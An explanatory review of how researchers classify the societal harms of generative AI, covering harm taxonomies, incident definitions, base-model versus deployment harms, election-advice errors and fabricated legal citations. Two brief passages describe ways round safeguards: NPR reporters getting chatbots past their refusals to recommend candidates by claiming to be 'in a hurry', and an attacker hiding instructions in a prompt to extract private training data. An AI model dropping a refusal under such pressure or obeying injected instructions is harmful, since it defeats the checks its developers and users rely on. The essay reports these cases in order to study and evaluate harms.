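# How researchers classify the societal harms of generative AI in use

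## What a harm taxonomy is and which systems it covers

A harm taxonomy sorts the damage a technology does, or could do, into named and defined categories. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a review and database of such taxonomies for artificial intelligence (AI), found 74 that met its criteria, all but five of them from after 2020. The taxonomies for generative AI cover systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Many of the harms they list don't appear when an engineer tests the software alone. For example, an illustrator may lose commissions because clients now generate their own pictures, or a user may put a stranger's face in a pornographic video. Both can happen without the model malfunctioning.

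### From a generative model to a deployed system

A generative model is a program that developers train on a large body of material until it can produce new material of the same kind. A language model, for instance, takes a stretch of text, calculates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adds one and repeats the process. This procedure doesn't determine what the text is for, so the same model can draft a cover letter or a fraudulent email. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *base system* for a model and components such as its training data, before the model has a particular application.

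A company that wants to offer, say, an assistant for bank customers then writes instructions (a "system prompt") that its software places in front of whatever the customer types, adds filters that block some requests and answers, and picks an interface. The interface can itself affect which harms arise. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) separates the language model from the chatbot, since a language model can work inside other software without holding a conversation, and a chatbot can run on fixed rules without a language model. In the paper's comparison, narrow tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, largely avoid the harms that arise from a conversational interface and from people's relationship with it.

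Customers also ask things the bank did not foresee, and the bank's procedures determine whether an employee reads an answer before anyone acts on it. A *deployed system* is a model inside a product or service that people use in a real setting.

Taxonomies differ in which systems they cover, and many are vague about it. Of the 74 documents that Slattery and colleagues collected, 27 do not define the kind of AI they cover, 13 concern large language models, and 10 concern generative AI. Solaiman and colleagues cover text (including code), images, video, audio and combinations of these, but exclude generative models inside robots, vehicles and military drones.

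The range of systems a study covers can change its findings. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 reported incidents involving generative AI and found that malicious use was the most common cause. An earlier study of 639 reports on AI of all kinds had found that most harms were not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the technology. Some of it may come from method, since the earlier researchers used language models to sort their reports, while Li and colleagues sorted theirs by hand.

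### Harm, risk, impact and incident

*Harm* is an outcome that damages people, their interests, their institutions or the environment, a definition close to Li and colleagues' wording. A 2023 scheme by Shelby and colleagues, quoted in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), describes harms as "adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's deployment and operation in the world". Under both definitions, harm is an effect on people's lives rather than a fault in the software. If a model states a false dosage, it has made an error, but the harm occurs when a patient takes the dose.

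*Risk* combines the likelihood of a harm with its size. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a report for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), give the example of a chemical plant, where an explosion poses a greater risk if many people live nearby. Slattery and colleagues use the word more loosely, to mean the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence involving AI, and the entries in their database include neither a probability nor a severity.

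*Impact*, the broadest of these words, covers any effect a system has on people and society, good or bad, over any length of time. But Solaiman and colleagues concentrate on harmful, measurable effects.

An *incident* is a single reported event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. The definitions in use vary around that core:

- Perset and Aranda include an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads "directly or indirectly" to harm. Harm can therefore precede deployment, as when a developer infringes copyright by training on protected work. An event that could plausibly have led to harm but did not, such as a near miss, is a "hazard".
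- Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, ask for a tighter causal link. The harm must be one that would not have occurred without the AI's behaviour.
- The AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, requires a "sudden" event that becomes public.

These differences affect the totals. AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, another public collection, both recorded a steep rise in incidents, but their counts differed widely. Hoffmann and Frase attribute the gap to different definitions and ways of collecting reports.

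All three definitions are hard to apply to *cumulative harm*, which builds up over many uses and has no single triggering event. Li and colleagues give the example of lost critical thinking, which takes months or years to measure and has no specific date for a newspaper to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, makes the same point about growing dependence on a system and subtle persuasion, and its counts probably understate both.

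A related problem arises when each event is small but there are very many of them. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites the chatbot Grok, which at its peak produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. One image might score 2 or 3 on the paper's severity scale, while all of them together might score 4 or 5. Each image has a victim and a date, so the images are better described as many incidents than as a cumulative harm in the strict sense, but a regulator who assesses cases one at a time will miss both kinds of harm. The OECD definition includes the words "series of events" partly so that small incidents can together count as a serious one.

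Confusing these terms changes what an analyst counts. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often the AI system encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in conversations where people in the United States sought support over them. Its sources include the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, which gathers news reports automatically.

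| Unit of count | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Harms attributed to those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, without duplicates and composite stories | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations with an unsafe response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
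| Share of those conversations with an unsafe response | 60% | 33% |

The number of database entries rises sixfold and the number of unsafe conversations rises by about two thirds, but the danger per conversation falls by more than two fifths. The second row jumps mainly because two of the twelve entries describe whole populations. One of these is an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

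The figures in the millions are rough. Mengesha and colleagues started from OpenAI's report that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that share to an estimate of American users of all chatbots and assumed that other companies' systems respond as ChatGPT does. Their simulation, which allowed for error, gave a weight of 59% to the reading that use grew while harm per use fell, and 10% to the reading that both grew. The remaining runs supported no classification. They also counted bad responses rather than injured people, and nobody knows how many of the four million conversations left somebody worse off.

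### The parts of a taxonomy and its uses

Harm taxonomies differ in what they sort. Li and colleagues sort incidents, while Slattery and colleagues sort 1,725 risks they extracted from earlier authors' descriptions, so the two sets of counts measure different things. If a category in the AI Risk Repository has many entries, authors have written about it often, but that isn't evidence that the harm is common.

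The categories need definitions as well as names, because the same word often covers different problems. "Privacy" may mean that a model does not leak personal details from its training data, or that people are free from government surveillance. A developer can test a model for leaks, but that test will not show whether police are reading people's messages.

The person doing the sorting, usually called a coder, then follows rules for awkward cases, such as AI-generated disinformation, which fits under both misinformation and malicious use. Slattery and colleagues put each risk only in the domain that seemed most relevant, whereas Li and colleagues allowed up to two harms per incident, so the harms they recorded outnumber the 499 incidents.

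Many schemes add other axes to their list of categories, such as who or what caused a harm, whether anyone intended it, or how severe it was. The OECD's severity scale runs from hazard to disaster. Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible from intangible harm because observers agree more readily about tangible harm. For example, anyone can verify a broken arm, but when a child watches a violent video and cries, an onlooker sees only the video and the tears, not the harm itself, which could be there without any tears.

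People use taxonomies for three main purposes, and each favours a different kind of scheme. Evaluators use them to plan tests. Solaiman and colleagues brought thirty experts together in workshops, first to agree on categories of impact and then to discuss which categories could be evaluated and how. They note that most taxonomies of risks and harms don't include evaluation methods.

Categories for recording incidents have to be simple enough for someone to apply from a news story or a complaint. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a form with 29 fields, of which seven are compulsory, including harm type and severity. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists uses for such records, including preventing a repeat of past harms, spotting new risks and estimating risks for insurance policies.

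Lawmakers need precisely defined categories, since a duty to report serious incidents covers only what the law defines as "serious". Perset and Aranda aligned their definition of a serious AI incident with the one then proposed for the European Union's AI Act. Mengesha and colleagues object that the Act's definition leaves out many harms that people would consider serious as a matter of common sense.

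### How the schemes developed

Most later work follows the approach begun by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind. Their *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) sorted risks into six areas and aimed to anticipate problems early enough to prevent them. A revised taxonomy followed in 2022. Other researchers classified harms from a wider range of technology. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), which reviews this history, highlights two of their schemes. Shelby and colleagues' 2023 scheme covers algorithmic systems, and Abercrombie and colleagues' *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) aimed to use language the general public could follow. Schemes for all generative AI, not only language models, began to appear in 2023. One, by Solaiman and colleagues, has seven categories for the base system and five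 for society.

The evidence behind the categories has changed. Weidinger and colleagues worked largely from literature and expert judgement. Li and colleagues started from the categories of Weidinger and of Abercrombie and revised them against reported incidents. This led them to add a harm they had not found in earlier work, in which AI-generated material overwhelms places meant for human effort. For example, magazines closed their submission portals after receiving too many machine-written stories. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) built its taxonomy from social media posts instead of existing categories. Its taxonomy fully covered 13 of the 24 subdomains in the AI Risk Repository, partly covered 8 and missed 3. It also included harms absent from the Repository, such as users' grief after a company discontinued their AI companion.

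Reported cases also show how hard it is to say where a harm comes from. In several of the incidents that Li and colleagues examined, lawyers or others submitted AI-generated falsehoods to a court. The researchers recorded that the model had presented invented material as fact and that the user had not checked it. Neither fault would have done the damage alone. Anyone who classifies such a case has to decide how much of the problem lies in the model, where a developer could find it by testing, and how much lies in the way people use the model. They also have to trace how that use harmed someone.

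## The line between harms of the base model and harms of its use

Solaiman and colleagues divide harms by what an evaluator can study, with one half of their scheme covering the base system and the other its interactions with people. In their view, base-system harms arise however people later use the system, while societal impacts "cannot be measured in isolation". Other researchers divide harms by date or by stage of development, and some doubt that anyone can judge a model's safety apart from its use.

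### Seven categories for the base system and five for society

After the experts agreed on categories in workshops, small groups of them reviewed the research on each one. They wrote down what to evaluate in text, images, audio or video, and where existing methods fall short. For the societal categories, they also suggested ways to reduce the harm. Solaiman and colleagues released the work as a preprint in June 2023. The preprint is now listed as withdrawn, with no reason given. Oxford University Press published the work in December 2025 as a handbook chapter with a shorter title, *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2025).

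The seven base-system categories are:

- bias, stereotypes and representational harms, as when an image generator draws nearly every engineer as a man
- cultural values and sensitive content, including toxic language
- disparate performance, meaning worse results for some languages, accents or groups
- environmental costs and carbon emissions
- privacy and data protection
- financial costs of training, testing and running the system
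- data and content moderation labour, meaning the conditions of the people who prepare training data and check outputs

The five societal categories have twelve subcategories between them.

| Societal category | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Trustworthiness and autonomy | Overreliance on outputs; trust in media and information; privacy and a person's sense of self |
| Inequality, marginalisation and violence | Community erasure; long-term marginalisation by exclusion or inclusion; abusive or violent content |
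| Concentration of authority | Militarisation, surveillance and weaponisation; imposing norms and values |
| Labour and creativity | Intellectual property and ownership; economy and labour market |
| Ecosystem and environment | Widening resource gaps; environmental impacts |

"Community erasure" refers mainly to filters that suppress a group's own speech along with abuse aimed at the group. "Resource gaps" are the disparities between those who can afford to build or study these systems and those who can't.

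### What changes across the line

Several subjects appear both as harms of the base model and as harms of its use. The cultural values in a system's outputs appear under use as the imposition of norms, and the cost of training appears there as a resource gap. Four other pairs show more clearly what an evaluator has to find out about the model and about its use.

For privacy, evaluators of the base system test whether it leaks training data, such as phone numbers or medical records. They can prompt the model repeatedly and count the passages that match the data. They can also use a "membership inference attack" to try to determine whether a particular record was in the training data, though this may work less well on language models. Neither method needs a real user. To assess societal harm, Solaiman and colleagues ask whether information has spread beyond the setting in which a person agreed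 to share it, and what that person lost, such as an opportunity or their reputation. They concede that such losses are hard to list and evaluate. A count of leaked phone numbers doesn't show how harmful each leak is. A leak may be harmless if the number belongs to a restaurant and dangerous if it belongs to someone hiding from a violent partner.

Tests of unequal performance compare a system's scores across languages, accents or groups, and may report the score of the worst-served group. This is difficult because the number of possible subgroups grows exponentially as evaluators combine traits, and there is little data on small groups. Marginalisation is even harder to measure because it develops over years. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of a lending rule that looks fair when a decision is made but can later worsen a group's position, because people respond to decisions and their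 responses affect later ones. Better performance doesn't always help. Some Indigenous groups have resisted AI projects, and including people without their consent can itself harm them.

Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, show what an evaluator would need to know to call a system unfair. They use a condition from political philosophy:

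*F*ʰ(· | *s*, *d*) = *F*ʰ(· | *s*′, *d*)

Here *h* is the system and *F*ʰ is the distribution of benefits and harms that people receive from it. The letters *s* and *s*′ are traits that should make no difference, such as two ethnicities, and *d* is whatever justifies different treatment, such as medical need. The system is fair if people with the same *d* face the same distribution of benefits and harms, whatever their *s*. Specifying *d* requires knowing the application, because what matters in a summary of patients' notes is irrelevant in a job reference. The benefits and harms are also hard to specify. When a bank's software approves or refuses a loan, the output is itself the benefit or harm, but Truong and colleagues point out that with generated text, the link between an output and who gains or loses from it is unclear.

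To measure a base system's energy use, researchers record electricity, hardware and running time and convert the result into carbon emissions, using tools such as CodeCarbon. They haven't agreed on what to include in the total, and equipment makers and data centres disclose little. To assess the harms of the system's use, researchers also consider where the damage occurs. According to Solaiman and colleagues, mining, water consumption by data centres and carbon emissions disproportionately affect the Global South. A figure in kilowatt-hours doesn't show whether the cooling water came from a wet region or a dry one. The total also depends on use, since it includes the energy for every answer the system gives.

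The base-system labour category covers workers who collect, clean and label data, while the societal one covers anyone whose job or wages a deployed system might affect. A company could pay its data labellers well and still sell a product that replaces translators.

### Data labelling and other hard cases

Data labelling is hard to place on either side of this line. Developers often hire crowdworkers through other companies, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, to prepare training material in small tasks. Some spend long periods looking at child sexual abuse material or graphic violence. The resulting harm is to people in society, and no test of the finished model would reveal it. Solaiman and colleagues nevertheless place the work under the base system, because the harm is the same however the model is later used. To evaluate working conditions, they compare workers' pay, breaks, psychological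 support and instructions with published standards for fair crowdwork.

The base-system half of the scheme therefore combines two ideas, that a harm doesn't depend on how people use the system and that an evaluator can find it by examining the system. Leaked training data roughly satisfies both. Harm from labelling work doesn't depend on how people use the system, so it isn't fully a societal-context harm, but a developer can't find it by testing the model either.

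Some harms in the labour category depend on use. Once a system is public, companies pay workers to check, moderate and correct its outputs. What those workers see depends on what users ask for, and the amount of work grows with the number of users. A person who reviews conversations with a companion chatbot will probably see more distressing material than one who reviews a tax assistant's answers, even if both products run on the same model.

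Solaiman and colleagues call community erasure a societal harm, yet they suggest looking for signs of it by testing again for unequal performance after a developer adds safety filters. Such a test would detect a filter that often blocks one group's ordinary slang, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had lost an audience or stopped using the service.

### Dividing harms by time or by stage

Some researchers avoid the question of what belongs to the base system by separating what happens before deployment from what happens after. The AI Risk Repository, for example, records whether each risk arises before or after deployment. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) divides research the same way, and argues that a developer's laboratory findings are insufficient because deployed products contain parts that laboratory tests may leave out. These include databases that supply a model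 with facts, filters that enforce company policy, and software that passes information between users, models and other systems.

The date shows when a harm appears, which may be long after its cause. If a chatbot gives out a phone number from its training data, the harm to the number's owner comes after release, but the developer collected the number before it. A system can also change after it is deployed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which covers the arguments and evidence companies use to show that a system is safe, points out that the owner of a product often doesn't control the model inside it. When the supplier updates that model, a product that has already passed its tests contains a new and partly untested component.

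Chen, Atkinson and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Harms*, use stages. They screened 1,986 records, kept 200 papers on text-based language models and interviewed ten safety engineers and policymakers. They then sorted the harms into five groups:

- *pre-deployment harms*, from training data, resource use and the labour that goes into development
- *direct output harms*, such as stereotypes, toxic text and factual errors
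- *misuse and malicious application*, such as fraud or attacks on other people's data
- *societal and systemic harms*, such as economic disruption, damage to democratic debate and unequal access to computing power
- *downstream application harms*, in high-stakes decisions, education, and professional or creative work

Separating societal harms from downstream-application harms is useful. When a hospital acts on a wrong diagnosis, an investigator can identify a product, an institution and a patient, but a fall in wages across an occupation may not be traceable to any single deployment. Solaiman and colleagues put both kinds of harm in the societal half of their scheme. A later framework by Weidinger and colleagues instead puts a layer for human interaction between a model's capabilities and its effects on society.

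The table shows where six cases fall under each method.

| Case | Solaiman and colleagues | Time | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers label violent text for training | Base system | Before deployment | Pre-deployment |
| Workers review a public chatbot's answers | Base system | After | No clear place |
| A chatbot gives out a phone number from its training data | Base system | Cause before, harm after | Pre-deployment and direct output |
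| Data centres use electricity to answer users' questions | Base system | After | Pre-deployment |
| Illustrators lose commissions | Society | After | Societal and downstream application |
| A hospital acts on a wrong diagnosis | Society | After | Downstream application |

Dividing harms by time works best for data labelling, and the stage-based scheme gives the same result there. But Chen and colleagues also discuss, under "pre-deployment", the water and electricity that a model consumes while answering questions, which happens only once people use it. They discuss illustrators' lost work twice, as economic disruption and as harm to creative professions. Anyone counting cases with this scheme would need a rule to avoid counting the same illustrator twice.

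Chen and colleagues accept that the stages overlap. An attacker who hides instructions in a prompt can extract private material that the developer collected before training, which links misuse back to the first stage. They also describe groups of AI agents in which one agent's false statement misleads another that is making an important decision, with no person in between. The direct output of one system then becomes a downstream harm of another, and Chen and colleagues think their taxonomy may need an extra dimension for such cases.

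### Is safety a property of the model?

All these schemes assume that at least some harms come from the model itself. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) object that, with a few exceptions, one cannot ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and its argument depends on what information the model has.

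Narayanan and Kapoor's first example is phishing, in which a criminal uses an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a deadline is near and that the recipient should open the attachment. That text is not malicious, and the model that writes it has no access to the attachment. A developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails, which would also block ordinary marketing. Disinformation works in a similar way, since a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy fifty times as much as false material did.

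Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about biological weapons. Most of the questions an attacker would ask concern biology in general, so a model that could never help an attacker would have to refuse all questions about bioengineering. They conclude that the main defences belong outside the model, at the places where attackers use its outputs. Email providers, for instance, already defend against phishing by scanning messages and blocking known malicious addresses.

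Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are unacceptable however they are used, so developers should train models to refuse all requests for them. Copyrighted text that a model has memorised is another exception. They originally included sexual images of adults made without consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person in the picture consented. Developers can still block all intimate images, and many do, because people lose much less from that than they would from a ban on emails. Developers don't know the context here either, so they decide based on how much people would lose from a mistaken refusal.

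O'Keefe (2024) replied two months later in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He argues that sometimes it makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse harmful requests isn't useless. O'Keefe and they disagree mainly about how often intervening in the model makes sense.

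Dangerous abilities are the best candidates for a larger class of exceptions. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company judged it too dangerous for public release. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that about fifty industry partners received access to strengthen their defences. Anthropic made that judgement before the public had used the model, so at least some safety questions make sense before deployment. But the same ability was useful to the partners, so the danger depended on who had access. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), sceptics have pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of hacking tests and launched without the same alarm. An ability can therefore be a property of the model even when companies disagree about what it implies for release.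 Narayanan and Kapoor had themselves recommended testing models for early warning of such abilities.

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested how much models' errors depend on the conditions of use. They gave 200 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models from seven families. Each model answered under six conditions, such as with no supporting material, with passages retrieved from a medical website, or with a short explanation by a clinician. The clinician's explanation reduced high-risk errors, meaning wrong answers that could plausibly lead to serious harm if someone acted on them, from 12.0% to 2.6% on average. The condition accounted for 45% of the variation in these errors and the model family for 8%.

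That comparison understates the model's importance. The figure for families leaves out differences between models within a family, which can include both small and large ones. In two of the six conditions, the model also received an explanation from a clinician who already knew the correct answer, which no hospital could provide for a new case. Across the other four, average accuracy ranged only from 73.5% to 78.1%. The study is good evidence that the material surrounding a question affects safety, but Wind and colleagues scored answers to a multiple-choice test and did not observe anyone using those answers to treat a patient.

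*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how the safety of the same answer varies with the user. The researchers collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to general questions about health and money. OpenAI's o3 rated each answer twice on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a user with a detailed profile. Answers that scored 5 ("safe") for the generic user scored 5 or 6 for users with few vulnerabilities, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users, such as people with low incomes, chronic illness and little support. In a second experiment, adding up to five personal facts to the questions didn't fully close this gap. The exact scores should be treated with caution because the researchers did not formally check o3's ratings against human experts. They still support testing the model alone for "universal"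 risks, such as help with cyberattacks, but call for separate tests where the same advice is safe for one person and unsafe for another.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) restates the case against a model-centred view by separating safety from security. An international standard defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and what is tolerable depends on society's values. Security means enforcing a boundary someone has set. Singhal compares a gun in a locked safe, which is secure, with a society in which people don't shoot one another, which is safe. An AI company that defines what its model may do and checks that the model stays within those limits has shown security. Singhal accepts that such limits can reduce real risks, which makes this view compatible with O'Keefe's argument. Singhal's argument is mainly against treating a passed model test as proof that a deployed system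 is safe.

### Who is responsible

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety is not a property of the model. This makes responsibility much harder to assign, because the developer, the company hosting the model, the user and, when email is involved, the email provider can all affect the outcome. If safety were a property of the model, liability would be fairly simple, since a developer would pay when its safety guarantee failed and otherwise owe nothing. They suspect that this convenience helps explain why people still see safety that way. As a start, they would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. A host can look back over hundreds of requests from one account, which is easier than judging each request as it arrives. They also think developers should bear some of the burden that harmful uses place on everyone else, since developers profit from the beneficial uses,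 but they see no legal tool to compel this.

O'Keefe's position suggests that responsibility should fall on whoever can intervene most effectively. Only the developer can test for a dangerous ability before release and withhold the model. After release, a bank or hospital knows who its users are and can decide when an employee must check an answer. This division becomes difficult when a supplier changes the model in ways the product owner can't control, because the owner must still answer for the altered system.

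Singhal traces responsibility further back, to the people who produced the training data, ranked the model's answers, wrote its guiding principles and set the thresholds for its tests. European rules already assign duties to developers and to organisations that use high-risk systems, but Singhal thinks they should also trace the model's judgement back to these people. Singhal recognises the risk of spreading responsibility so widely that nobody can enforce it, known as the "problem of many hands", and proposes holding people and institutions to account according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. A stranger whose forum post ended up in the training data would then bear almost no responsibility, while the company that wrote the rules for ranking answers would bear a good deal.

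The practical danger of Solaiman and colleagues' scheme is that developers treat the seven base-system categories as their whole responsibility and leave the other five to somebody else. A developer has the best access to training data, energy records and labour contracts, but it also chooses its customers and knows something about their plans. Those customers also choose which systems to use. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), which applies methods from safety engineering to AI, argues that general-purpose models are often too complex and opaque for work in which failures can injure people. An organisation doing such work may do better to build a simpler system whose behaviour its engineers can analyse.

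## How deployment context turns an output into a harm

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, researchers put voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. One of them, Anthropic's Claude, gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of a story by the American broadcaster NPR. This error prevents someone from voting only if an unregistered voter asks the question, believes the answer, misses the real deadline and has no later way to register. Those conditions are part of the *deployment context*, which covers who uses a system, for what, through which interface, under which rules and at what scale.

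### A false deadline at three layers

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) look for harm at three layers, each covering more of the context than the last. They use misinformation as their example, and the three layers also apply to the Michigan deadline.

At the *capability* layer, evaluators test the AI system and its components, including any filters. They could ask the system for the deadline in every district, compare its answers with official calendars and report the share that are wrong. Weidinger and colleagues warn that counting falsehoods doesn't reliably show how many people a system will mislead. A generated video of a cat scuba diving is false but fools hardly anyone, while a deadline that is off by a week is plausible. These tests also go out of date when the facts change.

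At the *human interaction* layer, evaluators study the people who see the output. They could show volunteers the false deadline, with and without a link to the official site, and record who believes it and who checks. Weidinger and colleagues would measure deception (whether people take the false output for true) and persuasion (whether it changes their beliefs or behaviour). Deception does not always change behaviour, since a voter might believe the wrong date and still register the same afternoon. Laboratory experiments can isolate causes well, but they may not match ordinary use, and small ones can miss small effects.

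At the *systemic impact* layer, evaluators look at the election and at public trust in information. They would want to know how many people failed to register, whether those people lived in the same places, and whether voters began to distrust genuine notices. The answers depend partly on other institutions. Michigan, for example, lets residents register in person through election day, so someone who misses the earlier online deadline can still vote. Researchers can forecast such effects before release, but Weidinger and colleagues think researchers can measure them only after deployment, because the effects take many users and some time to appear.

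Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, and effects also run from society back to the system. NPR reported that campaigns and influence operations already write material hoping chatbots will repeat it. A false statement found in a capability test may therefore be the result of somebody's use of the system.

### Who asks, and what depends on the answer

Kempermann and colleagues' ratings suggested that the same advice can be safe for one user and unsafe for another. Different users may also get different answers. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes a study of election answers by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III, who considered it too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

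NPR ran a small test in which reporters posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York. All five chatbots declined at first to recommend candidates, so an evaluation that stopped after one prompt would have recorded only refusals. The reporters got past most of the refusals by saying they were "in a hurry". After two or three prompts, Meta AI, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but not to the independent. Google's Gemini refused all three.

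OpenAI objected that NPR's test deliberately sought a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Usage data partly support this objection. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51% of those in the United States concerned elections or voting. Only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. NPR's test shows what a persistent user can obtain, and these figures suggest that few people try, at least with Claude. But on a service that handles very many conversations, 0.01% can still represent a lot of people.

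The harm also depends on what the user would have done without the system. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One expert said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with an ordinary search engine. The researcher Morgan Wack pointed out that traditional search was never neutral or perfectly useful. A chatbot that misleads a quarter of its users could still reduce the number of people misled if those users would otherwise have relied on a source that misled more of them.

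In some tasks, such as answering questions about how to vote, even a small error can cause harm. In the United States, registration deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places vary by state, county or precinct and change with each election. As States United's *AI and Elections* explains, an answer for the wrong state or year can make a voter miss a deadline. But many wrong answers about how to vote don't endanger a vote. In the seven-system study that NPR reported, 13.9% of answers in October were outdated or inaccurate, but only 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into skipping a required step.

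### The interface and its safeguards

The company Dewey Square Group did that study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) reported it for NPR the day before the election in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The results depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten.

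Anthropic replied that the researchers had used Claude partly through its application programming interface (API), which developers use to build the model into their own software. Some of the safeguards in Anthropic's consumer product may therefore have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had separately checked Claude's answers through the API and the website and found them comparable. If so, using the API probably explains little of Claude's error rate.

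The objection is reasonable in principle, because a test through a developer interface may miss improvements that companies make to their consumer products. Anthropic recently changed the default instructions on its Claude.ai website to improve answers to requests for voting advice. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company has added registration deadlines and polling places to ChatGPT in the United States, using data that Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials.

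The same argument arose in 2024, when testers put voters' questions to several models through developer interfaces and experts rated half the answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 described a nonexistent Californian service called "Vote by Text". Meta replied that Llama 2 was a model for developers and that the public would not use it to ask about elections. But an article in the Las Vegas Sun noted that public chatbots such as Perplexity Labs and Poe ran on it. A test through a developer interface can therefore misrepresent the model company's own product but accurately reflect products that other companies build on the same model.

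Products also change while researchers are studying them. Around February 2, 2026, Google AI began replacing some of its written summaries with lists of links, and States United found the change more pronounced for election questions than for others. An evaluator who counts false sentences would find none in a list of links, even though the list gives voters no guidance. Test results are useful only if evaluators record the date and how they accessed the model, along with its name.

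### Review and rules in the courts

Li and colleagues' incidents included court filings containing model fabrications that the user had not checked. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers used ChatGPT for research in an injury claim against an airline. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to the judges named on the fake opinions. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of such rulings, the judge punished the lawyers for failing to check and refusing to correct the record, as well as for the original mistake.

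*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, had identified 2,334 cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings by November 23, 2026. Eleven months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the figure at 712. But the number of new cases per quarter has fallen during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline.

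Some of this fall may be temporary. The quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, more than the whole database contained in late December 2025. Charlotin has apparently kept finding older cases, so the counts for the latest quarters may grow too. The database covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. It omits cases in which neither the judge nor the other side noticed a fake citation. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) describes a separate tracker for the United Kingdom, which had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October.

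*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the people in Charlotin's cases were representing themselves, though more than 800 cases involve licensed lawyers. People without lawyers often turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer, and they may not know how to look up a case. Legal training doesn't always prevent people from citing invented cases. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior British prosecutor who cited one in the High Court. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. When search results include AI answers, people can rely on a generative model without deciding to use one.

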